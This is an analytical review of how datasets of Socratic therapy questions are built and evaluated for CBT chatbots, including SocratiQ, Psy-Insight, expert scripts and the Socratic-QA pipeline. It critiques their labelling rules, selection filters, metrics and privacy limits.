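Baldo and colleagues use a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to label more turns than five psychologists could manage. The model classifies each turn five times, and they use the majority label. Its prompt contains the whole manual and a list of extra, narrower rules that sometimes contradict the manual.

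The manual tells annotators not to treat a question as inquiry by default, but the prompt does almost the opposite, labelling a question as inquiry unless it sets the focus, plans a step, or concerns how the client and therapist work together. A later rule allows the challenge label when the turn mainly tests a belief, by stating facts against it, asking if it is really true, or announcing a push. The conflict is clearest for support change. The manual gives "What feels most important to you about making this change now?" as an example of that move, but the prompt rules out support change for any turn that is only a question.

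This is how the two sets of rules seem to apply to some hard cases:

| Therapist's turn | Manual | Narrower rules |
|---|---|---|
| "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" | Inquiry | Inquiry |
| "What supports the idea that you'll be fired, and what goes against it?" | Challenge | Challenge, if testing the thought is the main point |
| "What else could explain the silence?" | Challenge | Inquiry |
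| "What is the worst that could happen?" | Inquiry | Inquiry |
| "How likely is it that you'll be fired?" | Challenge | Inquiry or challenge |
| "If you did lose the job, what would you do first?" | Inquiry or support change | Inquiry or action planning |
| "Isn't your manager probably just busy?" | Challenge or interpret | Challenge, interpret or inquiry |

The model receives both sets of rules at once, so its actual choices may be less tidy than this.

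Under the narrower rules, the label for "What makes you think so?" depends on what comes before it. If the therapist asks it openly, straight after the client predicts dismissal, the turn is probably inquiry. If the therapist first lists facts against the prediction, the turn is challenge. A developer who trained a chatbot on the challenge turns would therefore get more arguing and less open questioning. The inquiry turns would include the open questions, but also factual ones such as "When did you send the email?"

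The narrower rules have some merit because they may be close to what experts do in practice. For challenge, the model's labels matched the psychologists' labels better than the psychologists' labels matched one another. The experts also seem to have used the challenge label sparingly, as Baldo and colleagues count 66 challenge turns in the annotated transcripts, compared with 1,472 inquiry turns.

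### Worst-case questions

"What is the worst that could happen?" is the hardest of these cases, and Baldo and colleagues give an example. A client who has been putting off a decision about pay rates agrees to return to the subject. The human therapist asks the client to picture the deadline and imagine having just announced the new rates. This turn includes a question ("Can you try to visualize this specific moment?"), but its label is skill building because it begins an exercise.

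The researchers also had language models write the next turn. Of the 18 candidates, 16 received only the inquiry label. Two of the three candidates shown in the paper ask about the worst case, and one of those two asks about it in terms of what people would think of the client. The researchers use the example to show that models tend to keep asking questions when a human would do something else.

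Inquiry is a defensible label for these questions, since a turn that only builds towards a challenge does not count as a challenge. Decatastrophising also has no clear place in the scheme. None of the items behind the challenge label mentions a feared outcome. The closest item in the manual, on encouraging clients to think about, view or touch things they are afraid of, belongs to action planning and skill building.

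The example is weaker evidence that the models were only probing, because each candidate ends after one turn, before any follow-up questions that could have made it decatastrophising. The human therapist's turn also asks the client to imagine setting the rates, as the models' questions do.

A chatbot can still use move labels to decide what a turn is for before writing it. Baldo and colleagues made each move a tool that the model has to call before replying. Calling the challenge tool returns instructions to pick one belief or contradiction, point to something the client said, and drop the subject if the client does not engage. The researchers gave models four attempts at each turn from the human transcripts. With the tools, at least one attempt matched the psychologists' majority label 63% of the time, up from 55% without them. Adding the move descriptions to the model's general instructions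 helped less.

A match means only that the model chose the same kind of move as the human therapist. The question could still be leading or badly timed, and Baldo and colleagues warn that using a mix of moves closer to that of human therapists does not prove a model is clinically competent.

### Single utterances and the therapist's reaction

Researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid label smaller units and define function differently. They treat therapy as a learning process, in which the therapist's words prompt, encourage or discourage what the client says. Froján Parga, Montaño Fidalgo and colleagues applied their coding system to 101 sessions with 21 adult clients, looking for forms of speech that might correspond to particular functions.

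The system has eight categories. The most common is the discriminative function, which covers utterances that prompt a response from the client that the therapist then approves or disapproves of. Coders label approval as reinforcement, and disapproval and some interruptions as punishment. Four more categories cover utterances that evoke emotion, inform, instruct or motivate, and the last covers everything else. Coders work from video, so they can recognise an ironic "well done" as disapproval, which would be easy to miss in a text dataset.

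Under one rule, the label for a therapist's remark depends on how the client responds. Suppose a client reports having done all the homework and the therapist says, "Great!" If the client responds by saying how happy they are, "Great!" is labelled discriminative because it drew a new response. If the client was halfway through a list of completed tasks and carries on, it is labelled reinforcement. The automatic labeller in *Move by Move* could not apply a rule like this because it has access only to earlier turns.

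The original categories are too broad for classifying questions. "When did you send the email?" and "What makes you think so?" would normally both be discriminative. *Verbal interaction pattern analysis in clinical psychology*, which uses a later version with five therapist categories, gives "How do you feel about that?" as an example of a discriminative utterance. In an early reliability test of the original system, coders put more than half of what they recorded in the discriminative category.

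Later studies also looked at whether a question suggests its answer, a distinction missing from the ten moves. Echevarría Escalante (2024) analysed 60 recordings of Socratic debates and separated therapists' discriminative utterances with prompts from those without. In behavioural psychology, a prompt is an extra cue that makes a particular response more likely. In "What else could explain the silence, given that it's the end of the month?", the last clause is the prompt. In *Verbal Behavior Analysis of Expert and Inexperienced Therapists Applying the Socratic Method*, Pardo-Cebrián, Calero-Elvira and Guerrero-Escagedo (2022) found that therapists with less than two years of experience suggested the answer in their questions more often than therapists with more than six.

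The system also records how the therapist reacts to an unexpected reply, such as "I did miss two deadlines." This reaction is the best clue to whether the therapist had a set answer in mind. Coders would record "No, think about the stock count" as disapproval, but "Tell me about the deadlines" as another discriminative utterance.

A chatbot could learn from such records how to respond to an answer as well as how to ask. But the theory behind the system differs from Padesky's account. Echevarría Escalante describes Socratic debate as shaping, in which the therapist selectively reinforces statements that serve the therapy's goals. In *What works in the Socratic debate?* (Pardo-Cebrián, Calero-Elvira and colleagues, 2020), the style that seemed most effective was close to the argumentative debate of Albert Ellis, another founder of cognitive therapy. A chatbot trained to imitate that pattern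 might reinforce "they're probably busy" and discourage "I missed two deadlines". In Padesky's terms, it would have learned to steer towards a set answer, even if every question it asked looked open.

### Passages on Padesky's scale

Padesky's own instrument covers a longer stretch of conversation. Padesky (2020), in *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual*, divides Socratic dialogue into four stages:

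1. **Informational questions** draw out details of the client's experience.
2. **Empathic listening** responds to the client's mood and stays close to their words.
3. **Summaries** collect the important observations.
4. **Analytical and synthesising questions** ask the client to put the observations together and use them.

Raters score each stage from 0 to 4, where 2 means competent with minor problems. The maximum total is 16, and Padesky expects 8 to be the minimum for competence.

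The reply-time question does better here than under the ten moves. Padesky asks raters to consider whether informational questions set up a potentially effective line of dialogue, so a small factual question can earn credit for what it leads to. Questions that approach the topic from more than one angle deserve a higher score. The therapist in the running example asked about the email, the reasons for expecting dismissal, anything that didn't fit, and the manager's habits. Together, these questions might score a 3.

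The therapist's summary would do worse. It was accurate and included the evidence for the thought, but nobody wrote it down, and Padesky requires a written summary for a score of 2 or more. If listening earns 2 and the final question about how everything fits together earns another 2, the total is

3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8

which just reaches the expected minimum. The total hides how the therapist got there. Someone who asked and listened brilliantly but never summarised or asked the client to draw a conclusion would also score 8, from 4 + 4 + 0 + 0. A dataset should therefore keep the four separate scores.

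Raters score only the parts of a session where the therapist attempts Socratic dialogue or where it would be expected, such as when a belief needs testing. They can therefore mark a therapist down for failing to ask a question. If the client says, "I am going to be fired," and the therapist lectures them about unlikely outcomes, the passage still gets a score, probably a low one. A dataset containing only questions would omit this passage.

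Padesky also notes that when clients say "Yes, but…", the therapist has most often just given advice or drawn a conclusion for them. "Yes, but two people have already gone" would be a reason to recheck the therapist's previous turn, but not conclusive evidence, since a client can also object to a fully open question.

A chatbot trained on scored passages could learn that questions should build toward a conclusion, and that a summary should come before the client draws it. But a passage's score does not show which question affected it, so each passage gives much less guidance about wording than a set of labelled turns. Some criteria also need changing for text, because every summary in a chat is already in writing and a chatbot has no facial expression to rate.

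A chatbot could also lose points on Padesky's scale for following the instructions that Baldo and colleagues gave their models in *Move by Move*. Padesky wants therapists to repeat clients' exact words, because a paraphrase makes clients stop and check whether it is what they said. The models had to paraphrase the client instead of quoting verbatim. They were also limited to two sentences per turn, which leaves little room for a full summary.

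### Whole sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale

The largest common unit is the session. Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck's 1980 Cognitive Therapy Scale has raters judge a therapist's competence in a session on 11 items, including guided discovery, each scored from 0 to 6. On guided discovery, a therapist scores 0 for relying mainly on debate, persuasion or lecturing, to the point of cross-examining the client or forcing a view on them. A therapist scores 4 for mostly helping the client see new perspectives by examining evidence, considering alternatives or weighing advantages and disadvantages. A score of 6 also requires balancing skilful questioning very well with other ways of working.

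Pressing a conclusion counts as a fault under this item but not under the challenge label. The item also covers balance, which no label for a single turn can capture. If a therapist asks the client with the unanswered email ten good evidence questions in a row, an annotator could approve of each one even though the client feels interrogated. Padesky similarly warns that constant Socratic dialogue can leave a session with little progress.

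Session scores are therefore useful for comparing two chatbots or choosing which transcripts to train on, but they require a lot of judgement from the rater. Gumz and colleagues explain that raters of whole sessions must combine a large amount of material, usually without fixed rules. One rater might forgive a leading question because the rest of the session was open, and another might not.

They are also a coarse guide for correcting a chatbot. The human transcripts in *Move by Move* average about 46 labelled therapist turns. If a session of that length scored 2 for guided discovery, a developer would know that the therapist had relied too much on persuasion, but would have to reread the transcript to find out where.

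## Questions taken from people: forums, recorded sessions and expert scripts

Most therapy takes place in private, so researchers who want questions written or spoken by people have mostly taken them from online debates, therapy transcripts that were already published or licensed, and scripts that experts write for chatbots. Strangers in debates, therapists in textbooks and psychologists writing scripts ask questions for different reasons, and this affects what a chatbot can learn from their questions.

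### Building SocratiQ

Ang and colleagues built SocratiQ from the Reddit forum r/changemyview. They obtained posts and comments from January 2013 to December 2021 through Pushshift, an archive of Reddit data. They then removed moderators' comments and searched the rest for question marks and words such as "who" and "why".

A forum post can be many paragraphs long, so Ang and colleagues had to match each question with the passage it was about. They used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They paired each question with the most similar passage in the earlier posts, looked through some examples, and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.55. This left 110,050 pairs, in which the questions average 12 words and the passages 83.

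The cut-off probably favours questions that repeat the subject of the post. If the client with the unanswered email had posted on the forum, "Why do you think you'll be fired?" would have scored well because it mentions the firing. "Is there anything that doesn't fit?" has almost no content of its own and might have fallen below 0.55. In the session described at the start, this second question reminded the client of the stock count.

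To label the questions, the researchers first sorted them by word patterns. For example, "what" followed by "else" suggested an alternative viewpoint, and "why" followed by "think" suggested reasons and evidence. They then drew 600 questions from each of the six classes (Paul and Elder's five types and "others"), 3,600 in all. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose a type for each question, at five cents a task. The workers had to be in the United States and pass a twelve-question test, and about 40% of those who tried the test passed.

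The labelled set contains the 3,169 questions on which at least two of the three workers agreed. The rest, about one in eight, were excluded, so the set lacks the questions that people found hardest to classify. The workers also changed the labels assigned by word patterns quite often. Pattern matching had placed 600 questions under "others", but the workers left very few there.

Ang and colleagues used 80% of the labelled questions to develop a classifier and the other 20% to test it. The word patterns alone reached a macro F1 of 0.617. BERT, a language model fine-tuned on the workers' labels, reached 0.828. For the final version, the researchers labelled the remaining questions by combining the votes of several classifiers, then retrained BERT with these extra labels. This raised the score to 0.905.

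That score is uncertain because the test questions included only about eight "others". Macro F1 weights rare types as heavily as common ones, so a few right or wrong answers there could change the result noticeably. All the test questions had also passed through the word patterns and the majority vote, so they may not represent the full dataset. The researchers' own check of fifty randomly chosen questions of each Socratic type is a better guide to the full dataset. The classifier's label was right for 86% to 96% of them, depending on the type.

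The classifier labelled 33% of the full set as clarification questions, compared with 19% of the hand-labelled set. Ang and colleagues attribute the gap to clarification being the type the classifier confuses most. Another likely reason is that they deliberately balanced the hand-labelled sample, so its proportions don't reflect how often people ask each type of question on the forum.

### Generating questions from the forum data

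The researchers then trained three language models, GPT-2, T5 and ProphetNet, to write a question for a given passage. One version of each model received only the passage, and another also received the question type. All three models did better with the type. T5's score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the question that a forum user had asked, rose from 0.179 to 0.211. Scores this low don't necessarily mean the questions are bad, because many different questions can suit the same opinion.

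Part of the improvement comes from how the test worked. The classifier assigned the type label after reading the forum user's question, so the label gave the model information about the question it had to match. A chatbot in use would not have that information. Without the label, the models produced a question of the intended type in only 37% to 40% of cases. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that a human questioner decides from the context which type to ask, while their models have to be given the type.

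For each passage and question type, crowdworkers saw the forum user's own question and one from each of the three models that were given the type, and chose the one they would be most likely to ask. The forum user's question did as well as the best model's for only one of the five types. But the workers judged the questions as people who might ask them, and nobody who held the opinions in the passages described how it felt to be asked.

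In one published example, the writer of a post argues that people should regain the right to vote after serving their sentences. When prompted for a question about reasons and evidence, T5 generated "Why is it acceptable to deprive people of their right to vote?" The question is fluent and on topic, but it asks the writer to defend the view they had just rejected. In therapy, this would be like asking the client with the unanswered email why they are so sure their job is safe.

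### From a debate to a distressed client

People who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to challenge them. They usually explain the reasons for their position, which gives a questioner plenty to ask about, and they can stop replying whenever they like. The client with the unanswered email is frightened, has offered only 13 words, and may not think of the prediction as an opinion. "Where is your evidence?" is an ordinary reply on the forum, but this client could easily hear it as an accusation.

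The forum's tone also shows up in the data. Ang and colleagues listed the phrases that most influenced their classifier, including "What makes you presume" for assumptions, and "Did you not understand" and "What kind of dumbass" for "others". A developer can remove the insults by leaving out the "others" class. It is harder to remove the adversarial tone from the remaining questions, because phrases like "Are you implying" help mark a question as being about implications.

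The researchers did try their models on a worry. They took a text from a collection that people wrote about the COVID-19 pandemic. Its writer is concerned for their family's safety and worries about what isolation will do to the mental health of the people they love. The GPT-2 model wrote three questions:

- The first was "What does isolation have to do with your mental health or safety?" The writer was worried about relatives, so the question gets the subject wrong, and it sounds dismissive.
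- The second was "Why do you assume that isolation will lead to mental health issues?" This is a proper assumptions question, but the fear was reasonable and the writer had not claimed that harm was certain.
- The third asked whether the writer had considered that isolation affects the whole family. This repeats the worry back as if the writer had missed it, and might well make it stronger.

Ang and colleagues think such questions could be useful in counselling because they draw attention to assumptions and possible misconceptions. That seems too hopeful, judging by these three questions. A therapist would more likely ask what the writer had noticed in the family so far, or what had helped during earlier difficult times, and none of the three questions covers either.

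This was a single example, and the researchers did not report ratings of it from counsellors or worried people. GPT-2 is also very old, and a current model would be unlikely to confuse the writer with their relatives. The tone is a more lasting problem, because a better model fine-tuned on the same data would more closely imitate how people on the forum ask questions.

SocratiQ still has some value for therapy because it contains many ways to ask for reasons and alternatives. Some of its questions, such as "What else should we consider about the delay?", would need little change to suit a client. A clinician could read a few hundred and keep those they would be willing to say aloud. However, a chatbot cannot learn from the set how to tell when a frightened person is ready for such a question.

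### Therapy from books, transcripts and videos

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compiled the 520 English and 431 Chinese counselling sessions in *Psy-Insight* from existing text. They searched blogs, books and large collections of web text for the names of therapies, extracted passages laid out as dialogue, and had annotators check the labels. They describe the sessions as face-to-face dialogues, but they did not record them.

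This origin affects which questions the dataset contains, because textbook authors usually pick a dialogue to illustrate a technique and cut the slow parts. The Chinese part of Psy-Insight has 5,776 turns, or about 13 per session, and the English part has about 12 per session. By comparison, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), which analyses professionally transcribed therapy, reports a mean of 151 turns per session. Most of Psy-Insight's sessions are therefore closer to excerpts than to full sessions.

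Psy-Insight has labels for the therapist's strategy, such as reassurance, restatement and self-disclosure. "Question" is the most common, at 64.1% of all strategy labels, and Zhang and colleagues give 64.8% for the Chinese part. The label has no subtypes, so "When did you send the email?", "What else could explain the silence?" and "Isn't your manager probably just busy?" would all get the same label. Zhang and colleagues used the Chinese part to train the component that chooses a counselling strategy, but they had to add their Socratic methods separately.

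They also cite Psy-Insight as evidence that therapists in clinical practice ask purposeful questions in over 64% of their utterances. The dataset cannot support that, because it consists of dialogues that people chose to publish and its label doesn't separate purposeful questions from any others. The mix of therapies is also unusual. Chen and colleagues count only 191 sessions of CBT and 398 of solution-focused brief therapy, in which therapists ask more about goals and past successes than about whether a thought is true.

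One advantage of books over recordings is that their authors often explain what the therapist was trying to do. Chen and colleagues matched these explanations to the dialogue and used them to produce notes on the reasons for individual therapist turns. A note might explain that a therapist asked about the manager's habits to see whether a two-day silence was unusual. Language models helped match the passages and write the notes, so some of the reasons given may be model-generated guesses.

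Baldo and colleagues labelled fuller human transcripts with their ten moves. These transcripts come from *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts*, a collection that the publisher Alexander Street licenses to users. None of the moves is specific to Socratic questions, but "challenge" comes closest.

Several newer projects have also used CBT conversations between people:

- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, introduced RealCBT, a set of 76 dialogues that they transcribed from YouTube and Vimeo. Its labels give the client's problem, gender and attitude to the session. The researchers looked at views, likes and channel owners to judge whether a video was credible, but these can't show whether the client was an actor.
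- Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiaCBT*, collected 53 CBT transcripts from the American Psychological Association's website and a textbook. Annotators gave each segment one of 14 strategy labels. The whole discussion of the unanswered email would probably be a single segment called "working with automatic thoughts".
- Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Compass*, took 23 sessions from CheeseBurger Therapy, where volunteers and other peer counsellors have 15 to 20 hours of training. They labelled each counsellor utterance by hand with one of eight strategies. One of these, "guidance", covers helping clients to explore events, thoughts, feelings and behaviour, so it would include both factual questions and many Socratic ones.

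No public corpus of real CBT sessions labels the therapist's questions by Socratic type. The older Psych8K, for example, contains transcribed sessions but no explicit CBT labels, according to the dataset review in *CCD-CBT* (2026). The closest precedent is AnnoMI, a dataset from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons for change. Zhou and colleagues describe AnnoMI as the first publicly accessible set of therapy dialogues with professional transcripts and expert labels.

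Examples are scarce even though many sessions have been recorded. The study with 151 turns per session drew on 1,610 sessions with 37 clients, a total of 243,407 turns. Even if only one turn in a hundred tested a thought, that would be more than 2,000 examples, each with its surrounding conversation. Someone would still have to find and label them, and have permission to share the result.

### Scripts written by experts

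Experts can avoid the problem of permission by inventing both sides of the conversation. For *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025) had fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology write dialogues for a chatbot. They produced more than 1,800 utterances on 26 topics, using motivational interviewing and CBT. The dialogues are about physical activity, so they deal with step goals and obstacles to exercise instead of distressing thoughts.

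The scripts are trees that branch after each question according to what the client says, and the experts wrote a continuation for each branch. A tree can therefore show how to respond to several possible replies, while a recording contains only the one that the client gave. But the experts had to imagine the replies. If nobody foresaw "I did miss two deadlines," a chatbot that strictly follows the script has no good way to continue.

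In one example, the chatbot asks how confident the client is, from 0 to 10, about reaching tomorrow's step goal. The client says 7, and the chatbot asks why it is a 7 and not a 5. This prompts the client to give a reason for confidence, the daily walk to school. The chatbot then asks what would have to change to make it a 9. When the client doesn't know, the script provides some tips.

The same form could work for an automatic thought if the therapist reversed the comparison. If the client with the unanswered email is 7 out of 10 sure of being fired, "Why a 7 and not a 9?" draws out evidence against the thought, while "Why not a 5?" draws out evidence for it. A therapist who wants to weigh the thought fairly would ask both. The exercise script's writers have less reason to ask both because they already know they want the client to walk more. If a Socratic question should have no set answer,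 many of the script's questions are only partly Socratic.

The labels mark each part of a script as a therapeutic question, a reflection or general advice. The questions are numbered in order but not labeled by type. The numbering may be more useful than types would be, since it shows that the question about 7 and 5 comes before the one about 9.

Sun and colleagues tested the scripts with 43 adults, who each talked to four chatbots. One followed the scripts word for word. Another was GPT-4o with only a short description of the topic. The remaining two were versions of GPT-4o that used the scripts, either through fine-tuning or as instructions in the prompt. The researchers counted how many of the experts' questions each chatbot asked:

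| Chatbot | Experts' questions asked |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o with the topic only | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the scripts | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o with the scripts in its prompt | 96.4% |

The 12.6% shows only that GPT-4o asked different questions without the scripts, not that its questions were bad. But participants also preferred the version with the scripts in its prompt to the fixed script, rating it 3.07 out of 5 for empathy, against 2.53, and 3.74 for its use of motivational interviewing, against 3.13. Fine-tuning helped less, and was significantly better than the fixed script only in empathy. A team with a small set of good questions may therefore do better to put them in a prompt than to train a model on them.

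Writing full trees takes a lot of expert time, so Sun and colleagues also tried a lighter method. The experts supplied only the topics, the key questions and some optional advice. For each turn, the model first chose whether to ask, reflect or advise, and then wrote the words. In a ten-day study with 21 people, the lighter method worked about as well as full scripts while using less than 40% of the expert-written content. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the method is attractive because it requires so much less expert writing. A CBT team could write key questions about evidence, alternatives and coping, and leave the wording of the reflections to the model.

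### Who can share the questions

The collections differ a good deal in what other researchers can obtain:

| Collection | Source of the questions | Labels that apply to questions | What others can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocratiQ | Forum users | Socratic type | The dataset |
| Psy-Insight | Books, blogs and web text | "Question", with no subtype | The dataset, for academic research |
| Transcripts in Baldo and colleagues | Sessions and training demonstrations | Ten therapeutic moves | Transcripts only through a licence |
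| RealCBT | Public videos | None | The dataset |
| Transcripts behind *DiaCBT* | A professional association and a textbook | 14 strategies, by segment | A corpus of generated dialogues |
| Sessions behind *Steering the Compass* | Trained peer counsellors | Eight strategies | Generated dialogues only |
| Scripts by Sun and colleagues | Psychology experts | Question, reflection or advice | The scripts, on request and under an agreement |

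Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing dialogues from real therapy, and it restricts the surrounding conversation much more than the question itself. "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" doesn't identify the client, but the turns around it mention a leave request, a stock count and two colleagues who lost their jobs in the spring, and someone from the same workplace could recognise the client from those details. The question is therefore safest to share alone, but this removes the facts that made it a good question.

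Removing names doesn't fully solve this, and it can harm the data. When Chen and colleagues blanked out names in Psy-Insight, their fine-tuned models got worse. They used stock aliases instead, such as "Smith" for men and "Mary" for women, and made users promise not to trace anyone. Changing events is harder than changing names. If an editor disguises the client by changing the usual two-day wait to two hours, the question about reply times then produces evidence for the client's fear. The risk of identifying a client also grows with the length of treatment. The 1,610 sessions mentioned earlier average more than 40 per client and cover topics including childhood trauma and sexual abuse.

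Consent depends on what people thought they were agreeing to. Reddit users posted publicly and wanted replies, but few can have expected to help train a counselling chatbot. People in a therapy video presumably agreed to its publication, which is not quite the same as agreeing to its use as training data. A clinic building a better dataset could show clients the transcript after a session and ask whether it may share a particular passage. This would be slow, and clients who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the dataset would include the conversation around each question.

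Copyright and licences can block sharing even when privacy is not a problem. Baldo and colleagues say that they are not allowed to redistribute the Alexander Street transcripts, and plan to release only the synthetic conversations with the psychologists' labels. A partial solution would be to publish the labels for the human sessions with transcript and turn numbers but no text, so that anyone with a licence could match them to the transcripts. The Psy-Insight data are available, but the rights to them are unclear. One source is a collection called "book3", probably Books3, which contained many copyrighted books copied without permission. Publishers might object even if users promise to do only academic research.

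*Steering the Compass* does not distribute its copies of the CheeseBurger Therapy sessions, although the sessions are already public. It used them as examples in prompts for a language model and released 9,688 dialogues that the model wrote. Zhou and colleagues also used their annotated transcripts as examples for generating dialogues, since access to clinical records is restricted. This approach protects the original clients and produces far more data, but it prevents other researchers from comparing the generated questions with the labelled originals to see what the model changed.

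## Question sets written by language models

A language model can write a follow-up question to any client message in seconds, so a team with existing dialogues can collect thousands of questions without recording another session. The team often uses a program to select which questions to keep, and the program's scoring rules affect what a chatbot trained on them learns to ask.

### How Socratic-QA picks a question

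Zhang and colleagues built Socratic-QA from EmoLLM, a set of multi-turn counselling dialogues in Chinese. The origin of those dialogues is hard to trace because the paper credits EmoLLM to two publications, one of which introduced Psy-Insight.

For each client message, a language model receives the surrounding conversation and a template, and writes a direct question. It then receives the conversation again, along with that question, and writes a second version with a transition. For the client with the unanswered email, the two candidates might be:

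- **Direct:** "What else could explain the silence?"
- **With a transition:** "Waiting for your manager to answer sounds frightening. What else could explain the silence?"

The second candidate starts from the first, so the two questions will usually be similar in content. The choice between them is mostly whether to add a sympathetic opening, and seldom whether to ask for evidence, alternatives or a way of coping.

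The program adds each candidate to the conversation, scores it from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, and keeps the one with the higher weighted total. If they tie, it keeps the direct question. The weights below are the published ones, while the scores are illustrative guesses:

| Criterion | Weight | Direct | With a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
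| Semantic relevance | 15% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Interrogative structure | 15% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conciseness | 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Diversity | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Friendly tone | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The totals are:

direct = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.61

with a transition = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.79

The version with a transition ranks higher, and a frightened client might well prefer it. It scores better on relevance partly because it mentions the manager and the wait, and the program compares each candidate's meaning with that of the client's message. The program also gives empathy extra weight in conversations about anxiety, which would widen the gap.

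Suppose the second candidate kept its opening but ended with "How does that make you feel?" It would no longer test the client's thought. Even if its guidance score fell to zero and its other scores stayed the same, it would total 0.63 and still score higher than "What else could explain the silence?"

A separate instruction assigns one of the Framework's five methods, but none of the seven weighted criteria measures whether the question fits that method or whether the method suits the client's thought. The closest criterion is guidance, but a scorer could give high marks for guidance to a question that steers the client to a set answer. The scores also can't reflect a change in belief, because the scored text ends with the question and the client never answers it.

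The criteria also leave out safety. In one published example from the data that Zhang and colleagues used for counselling strategies, a client says they will end their life if they are laid off. A clinician would want to ask about suicide before discussing how likely the layoff is. Under these weights, a warm and concise question about the layoff could easily score higher than a question about suicide.

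### The missing candidates

Zhang and colleagues report that filtering removed 75.7% of the initial candidates and left 17,981 training items. Keeping one candidate from each pair would remove only 50%. If 17,981 is the remaining 24.3%, there were about 74,000 candidates, or 37,000 pairs. Every pair has a winner, even after a tie, so another step must have removed about 19,000 winning questions.

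The paper mentions keeping only responses with "clear superiority", which suggests that the winner had to lead by a minimum margin, but the published algorithm has no such rule. The missing rule could affect the mix of questions. A minimum margin would favour messages where a sympathetic opening changes the score a lot, probably the most emotional ones, while a minimum total score would favour questions that do fairly well on everything. Another team would need to know which rule applied to rebuild the dataset.

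### What the trained system does

The Socratic Inquiry Framework produces each reply in three steps. A strategy selector, trained on Psy-Insight, chooses from ten counselling strategies, such as questioning, restating or making a suggestion. A type selector then chooses a Socratic method. Finally, a small Qwen model, fine-tuned on Socratic-QA, takes both choices as input and writes the reply.

The full system scores 0.97 on proactive questioning in multi-turn conversations. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of directive questions that fit the aims of CBT. They took it from *Are Large Language Models Possible to Conduct Cognitive Behavioral Therapy?* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024), where it measures only the proportion of inquiries among all responses.

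Two very different questions would both count as inquiries in an example from Shen and colleagues, where a client manages to shower every day but not to do the housework. ChatGPT asks what the client thinks is the difference between the two tasks, which could start a useful discussion. Another chatbot, ERNIE Bot, asks whether the client has tried finding enjoyable activities, which is a suggestion phrased as a question.

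A higher score is not always better, because a chatbot that asks a question in 97% of its replies leaves the client few chances to take in a summary or be heard.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the results, with human ratings out of 3. The last row comes from subtracting the combined gains they report for the two selectors.

| Version | Proactive questioning | Professionalism | Authenticity |
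|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.97 | 2.79 | 2.82 |
| Without Socratic-QA | 0.85 | 2.40 | 2.64 |
| Without the strategy selector | 0.94 | 2.52 | 2.68 |
| Without the type selector | 0.95 | 2.54 | 2.74 |
| Without either selector | 0.56 | 2.64 | 2.69 |

Removing Socratic-QA lowers the ratings the most, so the dataset seems to help. The type selector adds only 0.02 to the questioning score, which is unsurprising because the score doesn't depend on question type and the selector chose the labelled type only 48.5% of the time. The score stays at 0.94 or above with either selector alone, so the system seems to need a signal to ask a question, but not one specifying the type.

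The professionalism ratings are harder to explain. Removing both selectors lowers the rating by 0.15 points, but removing just one lowers it by 0.25 or more. The model that writes the reply might do worse with half a plan than with none. It seems at least as likely that the ratings vary by a tenth or two of a point for reasons unrelated to the system, in which case the type selector's apparent benefit could also be chance. So could the small system's lead on authenticity (2.82 to 2.78) over DeepSeek R1, a far larger model.

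Eight graduate students and one senior counsellor gave these ratings. They played clients in conversations of at least ten turns and rated each reply immediately, without knowing which model they were talking to or whether it had the selectors. This blinding is a strength, but the professionalism guide gives points for practical help and concrete, step-by-step techniques, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by giving good advice. No scale measures whether a question was the right one for the client's thought. Every model had a perfect score for ethical safety, so that scale can't show which is safer.

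### Testing on questions from the same pipeline

Zhang and colleagues set aside 2,697 items for testing. They kept all the turns from each counselling session in the same set, training or test, so a model could not do well by memorising a conversation. However, they used the same templates and filter for the test set's reference questions as for the training questions, so a model can score well by learning the pipeline's patterns, including its flaws.

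If the filter usually selects questions with a sympathetic opening, most reference questions will have one. Model output that begins with "That sounds frightening" will then share more words with the references than output such as "What else could explain the silence?" The second output will score lower even if a therapist would prefer it.

This makes some of the reported gains hard to interpret. Adding the two selectors raised DeepSeek R1's word overlap with the reference questions, measured by ROUGE, from 0.14 to 0.26 on single messages. The type selector learned from the pipeline's labels, so the selectors may have just pushed the model towards the pipeline's style. The test cannot distinguish this from an improvement in the questions themselves.

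The human ratings avoid this problem because the raters supplied the client's side of the conversation and had no reference question to compare against. A better automatic test would use questions that therapists wrote for held-out passages without seeing the templates. Even 300 such questions would probably be more informative than the existing 2,697.

### SocraticReframe works backwards from the answer

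SocraticReframe, the method in *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting*, gives GPT-4 a negative thought, an already written positive version of it, and any background. GPT-4 then writes a chain of therapist questions and client answers to connect the two thoughts.

The researchers added these chains to three existing datasets:

| Dataset | Training items | Source of the thoughts | Background supplied |
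|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Psychology Frames | 6,679 | Tweets with a hashtag about stress | None |
| Pattern Reframe | 5,249 | Crowdworkers | A persona |
| Cognitive Reframe | 400 | Mental health practitioners | A situation |

The practitioners' set is by far the smallest, at about 3% of the total.

Some of the resulting questions are good. For a student who expects a bad grade, GPT-4 generated a chain of questions about how past essays went, what evidence there is, what the student would tell a friend, and how much one bad grade would matter. The chain covers evidence, alternatives and a feared outcome.

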